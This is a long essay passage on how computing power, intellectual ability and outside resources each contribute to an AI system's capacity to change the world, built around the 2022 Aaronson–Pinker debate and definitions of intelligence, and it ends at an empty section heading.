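# Computing power, intellectual ability and how much an AI system can change the world

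## The question and the debate that raised it

One of the basic disagreements about advanced AI is how far an AI system can change the world, and by what means. Its effect might come from having a great deal of computing power, from thinking well, or from something else, such as the money, laboratories and legal authority that people give it. These are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. A company that spends billions of dollars on computers also hires good researchers, and the system they build gets customers, tools and access that a weaker system would not.

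The answer affects what we should expect from AI. If computing power largely determines how much an AI system can change the world, a forecaster can learn a lot from the output of chip factories. If good thinking matters most, and computing power is only one way to get it, a better method might help more than a bigger data center. If laboratories and institutions set the limit, even a very capable system may change things slowly.

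The question took its present form in June 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on his blog (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, 2022). Readers need a few technical terms to follow the debate.

### Compute, models and agents

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, or the hardware available to perform it. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses this unit because these operations are among the most basic that processors perform. The paper notes that brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any comparison between brains and chips needs a rough translation.

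The abbreviations FLOP and FLOPS are easy to confuse. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes FLOP as a stock, meaning an amount of computation, and FLOPS as a flow, meaning operations per second. A petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10^15) operations, so a machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the safety report's estimate that the largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The one-petaFLOP-per-second machine would need roughly 3,200 years to complete a run of that size. Developers finish in weeks or months because they run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel.

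A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, software works through an enormous number of examples and slightly adjusts the numbers whenever the output is off. Training happens once per model. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it requires more calculation every time. The amount can vary a great deal, since a model can answer at once or work through thousands of intermediate steps first. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and it uses computing power for inference as long as it runs. So "a lot of computing power" might mean a large training run, a long time spent on one problem, or many copies of a model working in parallel, and there is no reason to assume that these have the same effect.

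### The exchange of June and July 2022

The debate arose from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continues a text from its opening words. Aaronson had been arguing about it by email with Pinker, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the blogger Scott Alexander and Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. They wanted to know whether ever larger versions of such a model would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. By Aaronson's account, he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities and the others by its blunders, though Hofstadter was also terrified of what would come next. Pinker then wrote up his position, and Aaronson posted it with his own reply and Pinker's response.

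Pinker's essay separates the question of whether human minds work the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether enlarging such models will lead to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do any intellectual work. He thinks human minds work differently. One reason is that GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words, which he equates to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child gets pretty good at talking after three years. He considers the question about AGI badly posed because he finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless. In his view, intelligence is a set of mechanisms for using information to reach some goal in some environment. A basketball play that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose on purpose, and a play that suits professional rules may not suit college ones. On this view, there are as many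 intelligences as there are goals and environments, and engineers will go on producing "just better and better gadgets", such as an automatic driver that doesn't also need to be a good babysitter.

Part of Pinker's evidence was that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show off its ability to imitate. People now use its successors for all of these every day. This counts against his forecast about engineering, but much less against the claim about mechanisms, which does not depend on how useful any one mechanism turns out to be.

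Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence, so he argued from an example. He said that a machine that could say whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster, would clearly count as superintelligent. If the brain's work is a form of computation, he argued, nothing rules out such a machine in principle, and whether anyone can build one is an engineering question. He expected much more clarity on that question by the end of the decade, partly from seeing whether language models learn to produce original mathematical proofs. Pinker answered that people who argue this way treat intelligence as "an undefined superpower", that speed is no substitute for insight, and that experiments limit the pace of science however fast scientists think.

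Davis raised a different doubt in the comments below the post. Aaronson had asked him to imagine a whole community of great thinkers, sped up a thousandfold, who produced a prize-worthy novel or research paper at every click of a button, and whether that would count as superintelligence, whatever one called it. Davis replied that the word matters because it implies that intelligence is a single quantity which exceptional people have more of. He saw very little reason to think that the qualities that made Jane Austen exceptional had anything in common with those that made the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan exceptional. He also said that a great novel comes out of a lifetime of experience as well as thinking. Aaronson then asked what would follow if a simulated Austen did write a thousand more novels, and literary scholars who could not tell which ones came from the original Austen found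 them as good or better.

This is a decent reply to anyone who thinks the feat would be unimportant, but it doesn't address Davis's point. He can grant that a thousand new Austen novels would be astonishing and still deny that the machine that wrote them would be any good at number theory.

The second round followed on 21 July 2022. The writer Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, had pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*, the statistical factor that links people's scores on different intelligence tests. This raised the question of why *g* should stop making sense just above the human range. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) printed Pinker's answer in full. He argued that *g* measures differences among people and describes no mechanism, so extending the scale upward gives an engineer nothing to build. He compared "superintelligence" with "superpower",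 saying that anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him, but that no single advanced physiology underlies flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength.

Aaronson took this as a large concession. By a "coherent" concept he meant roughly one whose instances we could recognise if we saw them, and Pinker had just granted that we could recognise a superintelligence. The remaining question was whether superintelligence is physically possible. Aaronson argued that it would be odd if the human brain were anywhere near the upper limit of intelligence, since the birth canal limits its size, the body can spare it only so much energy, and it faced no evolutionary pressure to be good at algebraic number theory.

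Pinker then turned to difficulty and incentive. He argued that the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s break no law of physics, but would be formidably difficult to make and of dubious benefit. He thought even driving, a single task with huge rewards for whoever automates it, was years or decades from being solved. Aaronson countered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums, and who asks why anyone would expect one machine to do such unrelated things. Such a machine now exists, although the sceptic would have been right that it was difficult to build.

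The analogy is good, though half of it supports Pinker. The computer did turn out to be one device for many tasks, but for most of its history programmers had to write a separate program for each task, which is close to what he meant by gadgets. The analogy doesn't show whether learning from data can replace all that separate programming.

### "Pure intellectual ability" and "computational horsepower"

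Before the second round, Aaronson wrote in a comment to Davis under the June post that the exchanges had convinced him that "the power or powerlessness of pure intellectual ability to shape the world" was at the heart of the AGI debate. (The comment is number 36 on the archived page, but replies from the time cite it as number 33 because the numbering later shifted.) He was coming to think it was the entire question, or nearly all of it. He saw a maximal view of that power as the theme that unites the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

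The word "pure" sets the ability apart from money, authority, tools and access to the physical world. Aaronson imagined AI systems that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The same systems could also design new kinds of fusion reactor from a vague verbal description of what someone wants, and generate new literary masterpieces by the thousands. It seemed obvious to him that the future would then belong more to those systems than to humans. He said that this was an intuition for which he had no knockdown argument, and that Pinker and Davis clearly had the opposite intuition.

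So he offered them a weaker claim, that civilization was about to embark on a "huge uncontrolled experiment" to find out what happens when narrow problem-solving ability grows massively while everything else stays more or less the same. The machines in their data centers might "churn uselessly" for lack of material from the physical world, or their new thoughts alone might change so much that radio and the Internet would seem minor by comparison. He proposed coming back to the question in a decade or sooner.

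The first feat took less than four and a half years. On 20 November 2026, Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger statement that includes the original. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library announced that they had full confidence in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), called the hypothesis the challenge that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous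 AI.

On Aaronson's larger question, the proof provides a good deal of evidence about ability but rather little about the power of ability to shape the world. It depends on the outside world less than the other feats he mentions, because a computer can check whether it is correct. A reactor design has to be built from real materials and approved by regulators, and a novel needs readers who find it a masterpiece. The experiment is also uncontrolled, because companies keep giving the models more tools, money and access as they improve, and there is no second Earth for comparison.

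William Benzon, who writes about literature, film and the mechanisms of the mind, saw another gap, between computing power and intellectual ability. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence*, a July 2022 post, he said he sympathized with Pinker and shared his fondness for mechanisms. In his first comment on the June debate, below Aaronson's post, he said he had initially read "pure intellectual ability" as something like "computational horsepower", or compute. He then corrected himself, writing that the relation between the two is "at best unspecified".

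Benzon thought compute mattered, and his example was chess. In the abstract, chess is no harder than tic-tac-toe, since both are finite games with simple rules. Chess is hard because the tree of possible continuations is so vast, which is also why engineers can apply more computation to it fairly directly. Images, language and common sense have no such tree. Benzon said extra compute had helped there, but had not produced machines that match the best humans the way chess programs had matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. He made that judgment in 2022, but the distinction behind it still holds, because in a domain without a ready-made tree, someone has to find a method that turns computation into competence before more computation helps.

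Pinker had used the same metaphor in his essay, where he wrote that horsepower is a meaningful variable but does not explain how cars move. Aaronson praised Benzon's comment in his reply and argued that research tends to arrive at clear definitions of its central concepts and seldom starts with them. He may well be right about research, but his reply left the relation between horsepower and ability unspecified.

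Aaronson asks what intellectual ability does to the world, and Benzon's remark raises the prior question of where that ability comes from and what it takes to produce. The process then looks like a chain. Training and inference convert compute into ability, at a rate that depends on the methods and the data. Ability produces ideas, such as a proof or a reactor design, if thinking can solve the problem and the necessary facts are already known. Ideas have effects once somebody tests them, pays for them, builds them and gets permission to use them. Benzon's doubt is about the link from compute to ability. Davis questions whether ability is one thing at all, and Pinker's point about experiments bears on the later links. Aaronson's intuition is right only if every link holds, and we can't tell how much a thousandfold increase in compute would change the world without knowing how much of the increase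 carries through each link.

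## What "pure intellectual ability" can mean

Whether more computing power makes a system more able depends partly on what we mean by ability. Some definitions of intelligence count everything a system achieves, including what it achieves by sheer amount of calculation. Some divide the achievement by the resources used, and others don't include computing power at all. So two people who agree on every fact about a program can disagree about whether it became more intelligent when it was moved to a faster computer.

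No experiment will show which definition of intellectual ability is correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same problem in defining "probability". Carnap asked whether such a definition was more satisfactory than its rivals, because he thought it made little sense to ask whether it was right. He had four criteria: a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws. He also noticed that people who argued about probability often meant different things by the word. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run.

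Arguments about intelligence seem to involve a similar confusion. To be useful for Aaronson's question, a definition has to leave open how much intelligence changes the world, and for Benzon's it has to distinguish better thinking from more calculation. Most well-known definitions fail to meet one or the other of these requirements.

### Attaining goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists his definition among many others. In the essay that Aaronson published, Pinker defined intelligence in nearly the same way, as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information, in his sense, meant performing computations that embody the laws of the world, such as logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.

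McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" partly serves the same purpose as Aaronson's word "pure", because it excludes advantages that are not computational, such as a boxer's reach or a bank's capital. But it does not separate the amount of computation from its quality. Suppose a chess program examines possible continuations and picks the most promising move. On a machine a thousand times faster, it examines far more continuations in the same time and wins more games. By McCarthy's definition it is now more intelligent, although its code is unchanged. The definition therefore counts computing power as part of intellectual ability, which is close to how Benzon first read Aaronson's phrase.

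Andrew Gauthier, commenting under the June post, thought that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that devises it when he counted as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. The same basketball player can devise strategies for professional and college rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. This seems right to me but incomplete, because it needs some way to describe how wide a system's range is.

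### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to put that range into a formula. They began with informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, some 70 of them according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

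Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

The letter π stands for the agent, meaning the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which responds to an action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.

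K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. An environment with a ten-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a thirty-bit description gets about a billionth, so simple environments dominate the sum.

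Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8. A polynomial with much larger coefficients also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but we consider someone who predicts 58 less intelligent.

Specialized systems tend to rank low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, scores very low because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but badly in nearly all others. A crude program that records its observations, actions and rewards, and then mostly repeats the actions that brought the most reward, scores higher because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

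An ideal agent that Hutter named AIXI achieves the highest possible score. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its experience, weights them by simplicity and past evidence, works through every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if K were known, Legg and Hutter say, the rest of the calculation would be infeasible in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which Legg wrote with Joel Veness, describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

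The formula does not represent the computation an agent performs. It represents the agent only as a rule for choosing actions, and the environment does not change until the agent acts. An agent that needs a second per move and one that needs a billion years get the same score if they choose the same moves.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left out limits on resources. Other researchers had included them in their definitions, among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who spoke of making the best possible use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter thought such a clause was either superfluous, if every real system has limited resources anyway, or wrong. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not seem more intelligent than the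 person just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter applied the same reasoning to an old objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. They answered that they didn't care how inefficient an agent was, as long as it could solve a huge range of problems.

The rat is a good argument about how we use the word, but the look-up table shows the drawback of the definition. If only the output matters, a brilliant method and a gigantic table can be equally intelligent, and nobody can use the score to work out how much of a system's success came from computing power. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests restating the measure with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which takes into account how long a program runs as well as how short it is. This doesn't solve the problem, because it accounts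 for the computation needed to produce the environment but not the computation the agent uses.

### When power follows by definition

Pinker complained that most descriptions of AGI are circular. "Smarter than humans in every way", for instance, presupposes that we know what "smarter" means. Defining intelligence in terms of goals avoids this circularity but creates another when we ask, as Aaronson did, how much pure intellectual ability can shape the world. If intelligence means attaining goals in the world, and those goals include changing it, then a very intelligent system shapes the world by definition. No observation could count against the claim, because we would have to conclude that any system that failed to shape the world wasn't very intelligent.

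Legg and Hutter argue this way openly in their reply to Block, writing that an agent with a very high score is "by definition" able to operate successfully in a wide range of environments. This does no harm in their paper, since they were proposing a definition, but it does when someone measures ability in one sense and draws conclusions in another. For example, someone might call a model highly intelligent because it gets excellent marks in mathematics and programming exams, then conclude that it will achieve its goals because highly intelligent systems do. "Intelligent" means exam performance in the first step and worldly success in the second, and the exams provided no evidence about worldly success.

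One way to isolate intellectual ability is to hold everything except the thinking fixed. If two people reason equally well but one has inherited a fortune, the heir will attain more goals, and a careless reading of Pinker's definition would make the heir more intelligent. To find the computational part, we would have to give both people the same money, tools and permissions and then compare results. Legg and Hutter's formula already does this, because all agents face the same environments from the same starting point.

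The remaining question is how steeply results rise with ability when the position stays the same. In some environments they don't rise at all. Legg and Hutter describe one with a rich and complicated structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing would do as well there as AIXI. In a fair lottery, too, no amount of thought improves anyone's choice of ticket. In chess, by contrast, thinking decides nearly everything. Aaronson and Pinker can be understood as disagreeing about how much the real world resembles chess.

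Chen's proposal helps with this, although he uses it differently. After reviewing six families of definition, he favours one that combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions, which he calls "gainability". He includes gainability because definitions based on prediction alone do not explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. It is reasonable to want a general theory of intelligence to explain this, but for Aaronson's question it seems better to keep only prediction in the definition and treat the benefit as what we want to explain. A seismologist who could forecast every earthquake, but whom nobody believed, would have plenty of ability but very little effect.

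### Dividing by the resources

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky took resources into account. In essays from 2008, he proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power depends on what fraction of all possible outcomes are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it brought about. If the fraction is 1/1,024, the system has exerted ten bits of optimization power, because halving the full set of outcomes ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it.

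On this definition, the chess program that moved to a faster machine probably became less intelligent, because it uses a thousand times as much computation to get somewhat better outcomes. Legg and Hutter describe a similar quantity, intelligence per unit of computational resources, and call it a key goal of AI research, but they don't think it is what the word "intelligence" means.

Dividing by resources isolates the quality of the method, as Benzon's question requires, but it gives awkward results if we take it literally. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature with almost no computation, so it gets a very high score. Yudkowsky excluded such cases by requiring that the optimization work across many different domains. It is harder to decide which resources to count. If we spread the resources used in training over all the answers, a model becomes more intelligent by this measure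 whenever it gains customers. If we leave them out, a model that took a whole data center to train can look very efficient.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This efficiency depends on the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (for instance, practice time) and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. On this view, skill is only an output, and a developer can produce as much of it as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice.

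GPT-3 does badly by this standard, because by the figures in Pinker's essay it needed more than three thousand times as much language as a child does. But Chollet's definition counts only the experience a system uses, not the computation. A system that saw only five examples and then calculated for a month would look very efficient. The definition therefore doesn't tell us how ability relates to computing power.

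A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. I think this is about right. We would hardly call an old physicist unintelligent because she had stopped learning new subjects quickly.

### The factor g and its limits

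Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the statistical summary of this tendency *g*. Statisticians calculate it by finding the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation among people.

The tendency is fairly strong. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. For comparison, the grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76. With two tests, a correlation of 0.72 means that a single combined score captures 86 percent of the total variation. But the calculation always produces such a score, and it would capture 50 percent even if the tests were uncorrelated. This is part of why Pinker is unimpressed that *g* is one-dimensional.

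Pinker compares *g* to horsepower and thinks it reflects the speed of transmission between neurons, the amount of neural tissue and other contributors to the brain's general efficiency. If he is right, the comparison is closer than he may have intended, because *g* reflects the biological counterpart of computing power, along with everything else that makes some brains work better than others.

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg had already discussed at length Constantin's question of whether *g* still makes sense above the human range. In the answer that Aaronson printed, Pinker also compared *g* to an overall rating in a consumer magazine. He said that a car with a more powerful engine probably has a better sound system too, but nobody can design a supercar by extrapolating the rating. He added that if superintelligence means extremely high IQ scores, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few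 lines of code could already remember strings of digits far better than any human.

The digit example shows what goes wrong with the extrapolation. People with a good memory for digits tend to have other abilities too, probably because the same healthy brain supports them all. That connection doesn't hold for machines, since a programmer can give one a perfect memory for digits and nothing else. Legg and Hutter make the same objection to giving computers IQ tests. Unlike a person who takes the test, a computer might be just a bundle of routines for answering IQ questions.

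Modern models, however, are not bundles of that sort, and Alexander has a good case here. GPT-4 beat both GPT-3 and GPT-2 on the verbal and math parts of the SAT. He thinks of intelligence, like strength, as a useful set of correlated abilities, and he expects a larger network with more training data to improve at many tasks together. He says critics used to mock this idea by comparing it to thinking that a car with enough horsepower wouldn't need pistons or spark plugs. By his account, OpenAI then succeeded by trying more or less what they had mocked.

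He puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence among humans at about 0.2, which means size explains only 4 percent of the variation. But human brains differ little in size compared with the difference between a frog's brain and a person's, or between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Size can explain much more of the variation in ability across those wider ranges than it does among people.

Aaronson added in the comments that language models had first struggled with basic arithmetic, then mastered it but struggled with multi-step word problems. By 2022 they had pretty much mastered those too, but still failed at elite competitions. He pointed out that human students go through the same stages, and asked how to explain this without supposing that mathematical ability exists and that the models were gaining more of it.

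Davis replied that the order was not the same at all. GPT-3 did much worse on one-digit problems with two operations, such as (1 + 7) × 3, than on a single operation with four-digit numbers. Another system could integrate "nightmarishly complex" expressions, but only if the variable was called *x*, and it had no concept of a definite integral.

Since then the models have moved from competitions to research mathematics and, as Aaronson reported in November 2026, to a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so his rough sequence has held up better than one might have guessed. Davis's examples are still a good warning against inferring the details from the sequence. Neither man's evidence shows whether a machine that is better at mathematics will also be better at running a business.

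Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and argue that reducing general intelligence to one number requires arbitrary choices about which kinds of task to include, how to weight them and how to combine the results. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model with other weights would give a very different number. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make. They also point out that human generality has limits, since a person in the deep sea or interstellar space can achieve very few goals.

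Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works against precise scores, but it doesn't rule out all comparisons. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a parody about "largeness", in which it's unclear whether a machine reaches the human level by matching the average person's height, volume or weight. Since there are infinitely many measures, the parody continues, surely every machine will be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. The joke works because a cruise ship is larger than a person despite these difficulties. When one system is better at nearly everything we care about, it hardly matters how we weight each ability. The weighting matters when each system has its own strengths, which is the situation Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

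### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

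Aaronson's examples include all of these. His Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster illustrates speed, and the thousands of copies that talk to one another illustrate a collective. By July he was asking for quality, in the form of a mind whose insight would exceed that of the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an ordinary person's. He said explicitly that he did not mean mere memory or calculation speed.

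Faster chips speed up any method that can use them, and more chips allow more copies, though somebody has to organize them so that they don't all do the same work. It is much less obvious whether more computing power also improves quality. Part of the answer comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

It can also be hard to tell quality from speed by looking at the results. A chess program that searches faster finds sacrifices that a commentator would call deep. An opponent who sees only the moves cannot know whether the program understood the position better or searched another billion continuations. To find out, we would have to know how much computation went into each move.

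Psychologists since Raymond Cattell have drawn another distinction, independent of Bostrom's, between crystallized intelligence, roughly what a person already knows and can do, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to work out something new. An experienced doctor may recognise a rare disease at once because she has seen it before, while a bright student identifies it after an hour of reasoning from anatomy. AI systems have both. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used trained networks to judge a position almost instantly and then a search to explore what might follow. Training compute mostly goes into stored knowledge, and inference compute is used for thinking on the spot. This is another reason why we can infer so little about ability from a single figure for "compute", since the same number of operations might have gone into learning beforehand or into thinking now.

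In the summer of 2022, Benzon tried to list the ingredients, though he admitted that he was making the list up as he typed. He named five: speed or compute, IQ, an inherited part of intellectual technique, a learned part of technique, and luck, which he also called starting position. By technique he meant the tactics and strategies that made Einstein more effective than colleagues who may have had equally high IQs. To illustrate starting position, he imagined two equally skilled prospectors looking for diamonds on foot. One lives within 100 miles of a major deposit and the other more than 3,000 miles from one, so the first will probably find diamonds sooner.

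Benzon thinks that people who put their hopes in scale expect a suitable architecture and a huge amount of data to handle everything on the list except compute, without anyone having to think about those items.

The list helps correct the idea that ability is a single thing, but its items overlap. If Pinker is right about what IQ tests measure, IQ already includes some of the speed. A neural network learns technique through training, so the compute used to train it becomes technique it can use later. Benzon himself wasn't sure how to apply the distinction between inherited and learned technique to machines, but suggested it might correspond to hardware and software. Starting position probably shouldn't count as ability, but it matters for fair comparisons, since a model that has read the relevant papers starts much closer to the diamonds than a person who hasn't.

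### Comparing two systems

An invented example shows why so many of these disputes remain unresolved. System A scores 50 on a test with one unit of inference compute per question and gains 5 points each time its compute increases tenfold. System B scores 40 with one unit but gains 10 points per tenfold increase. Diminishing returns like these are common. The computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out in a comment on the June debate that a model ten times bigger is usually somewhat better, but not ten times better.

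| Units of inference compute | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 80 |

The systems tie at 100 units. A is better with fewer units, and B is better with more. The question of which system is more able has no answer until someone fixes a budget. One laboratory could test both systems with 10 units and another could test both with 1,000, and they could publish opposite rankings without either making a mistake.

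The most straightforward reading of ability is therefore performance at an equal budget. This measure suits anyone choosing between systems, and it keeps a richer developer from passing off more computation as a better method. Its weakness is that the ranking can depend on which budget someone chooses. A hospital that needs an answer in two seconds and a mathematician who can wait a month may correctly rank A and B differently.

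Performance per unit of compute comes closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. It is better measured by fixing a score and comparing how much compute each system needs to reach it. Dividing points by units would give A 50 points per unit with the smallest budget and 0.007 with the largest, making it look about 7,000 times worse after it has improved by 20 points. To score 55, A needs 10 units and B about 32, but to score 70, A needs 10,000 and B only 1,000. So even efficiency depends on how hard the task is, and a method that wastes compute on easy questions may be the more efficient one for hard questions.

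Pure intellectual ability can mean performance with unlimited compute, which is the reading behind AIXI. If the test has a maximum of 100 points and the trends continue, B reaches it at a million units of compute and A at ten billion, after which they are equally able. This reading helps show whether a method has a limit that no amount of hardware can raise. A system that never considers a certain kind of solution will not find one, however long it runs. But this reading gives far too much credit to brute force. A very simple program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. With unlimited compute it would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof, but on any computer we could build it would hardly get past the trivial ones.

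## Training: how cheap computing power became ability

Many leading AI researchers of the 1970s thought the essential task was to find the laws of intelligence, and that building the machine would then be trivial. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), saw some scientific snobbery in this view. He thought the computers of his day were about a million times too weak, and that the lack of computing power misdirected the whole field.

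### From raw power to the bitter lesson

Moravec reached his figure in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system carries out ten billion simple operations, such as detecting an edge at one point of an image, every second. The PDP-10, a typical computer in the big AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, or about 6,000 operations a second. Second, he assumed that the whole brain has 40 billion neurons that can each start or stop firing a thousand times a second, which by his measure came to about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

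He compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but it was very difficult with a weak engine. Engineers learned aerodynamics best after they had some bad aeroplanes to study. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. More computing power would let AI researchers compare rival schemes by experiment instead of looking for shortcuts that might not exist.

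Moravec expected human-equivalent hardware to cost a million dollars within about ten years, but he was wrong by decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have such hardware in the 2020s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he also complained that advanced AI systems had been stuck for decades at a million instructions per second, which he considered equivalent to an insect's brainpower.

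John McCarthy replied to Moravec's 1976 essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. By Moravec's numbers, a newer model of the PDP-10 should be able to process a million-point picture fully in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if only power was missing, somebody could therefore demonstrate machine vision by leaving the computer on overnight.

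This objection holds for running a finished program, which a shortage of computing power should only slow down. But nobody had a finished program, and finding one through learning could take far more computation. If a program had to learn to see from a million such pictures, the same computer would have needed about a thousand years for a single pass through them. McCarthy himself granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

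Four decades later, Sutton (2019) reviewed the record in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in *The Bitter Lesson*, and found the same sequence in each. Researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first and was satisfying to do, but then progress levelled off, and eventually a more general method that used far more computation overtook their systems. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for instance, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of speech and more computation.

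Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, attributed the pattern to the falling price of computing. If the available computation is fixed, building in human knowledge is almost the only way for a researcher to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, massively more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. He named two methods, search and learning, that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

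Sutton's lesson concerns general methods that also gain a reasonable amount from each extra unit of computation, and somebody had to invent those methods. People sometimes shorten the lesson to "compute wins", which leaves out this requirement. A program that lists every possible proof is as general as a method can be, yet it is useless. Sutton's examples are also successes, and he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computing power and failed.

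In a comment under the June 2022 debate, Aaronson admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict" the success of deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers. He had known the thesis, which he associated with Kurzweil, that human-level AI would appear once machines had as many computing cycles as the brain, but it had struck him as one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He used to explain that cycles weren't "magical pixie dust" and that working out what to do with them might take centuries. By 2022 he thought the thesis "contained more rightness than almost anyone imagined back in 2000". He also gave credit to new ideas, including the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

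### One step of training

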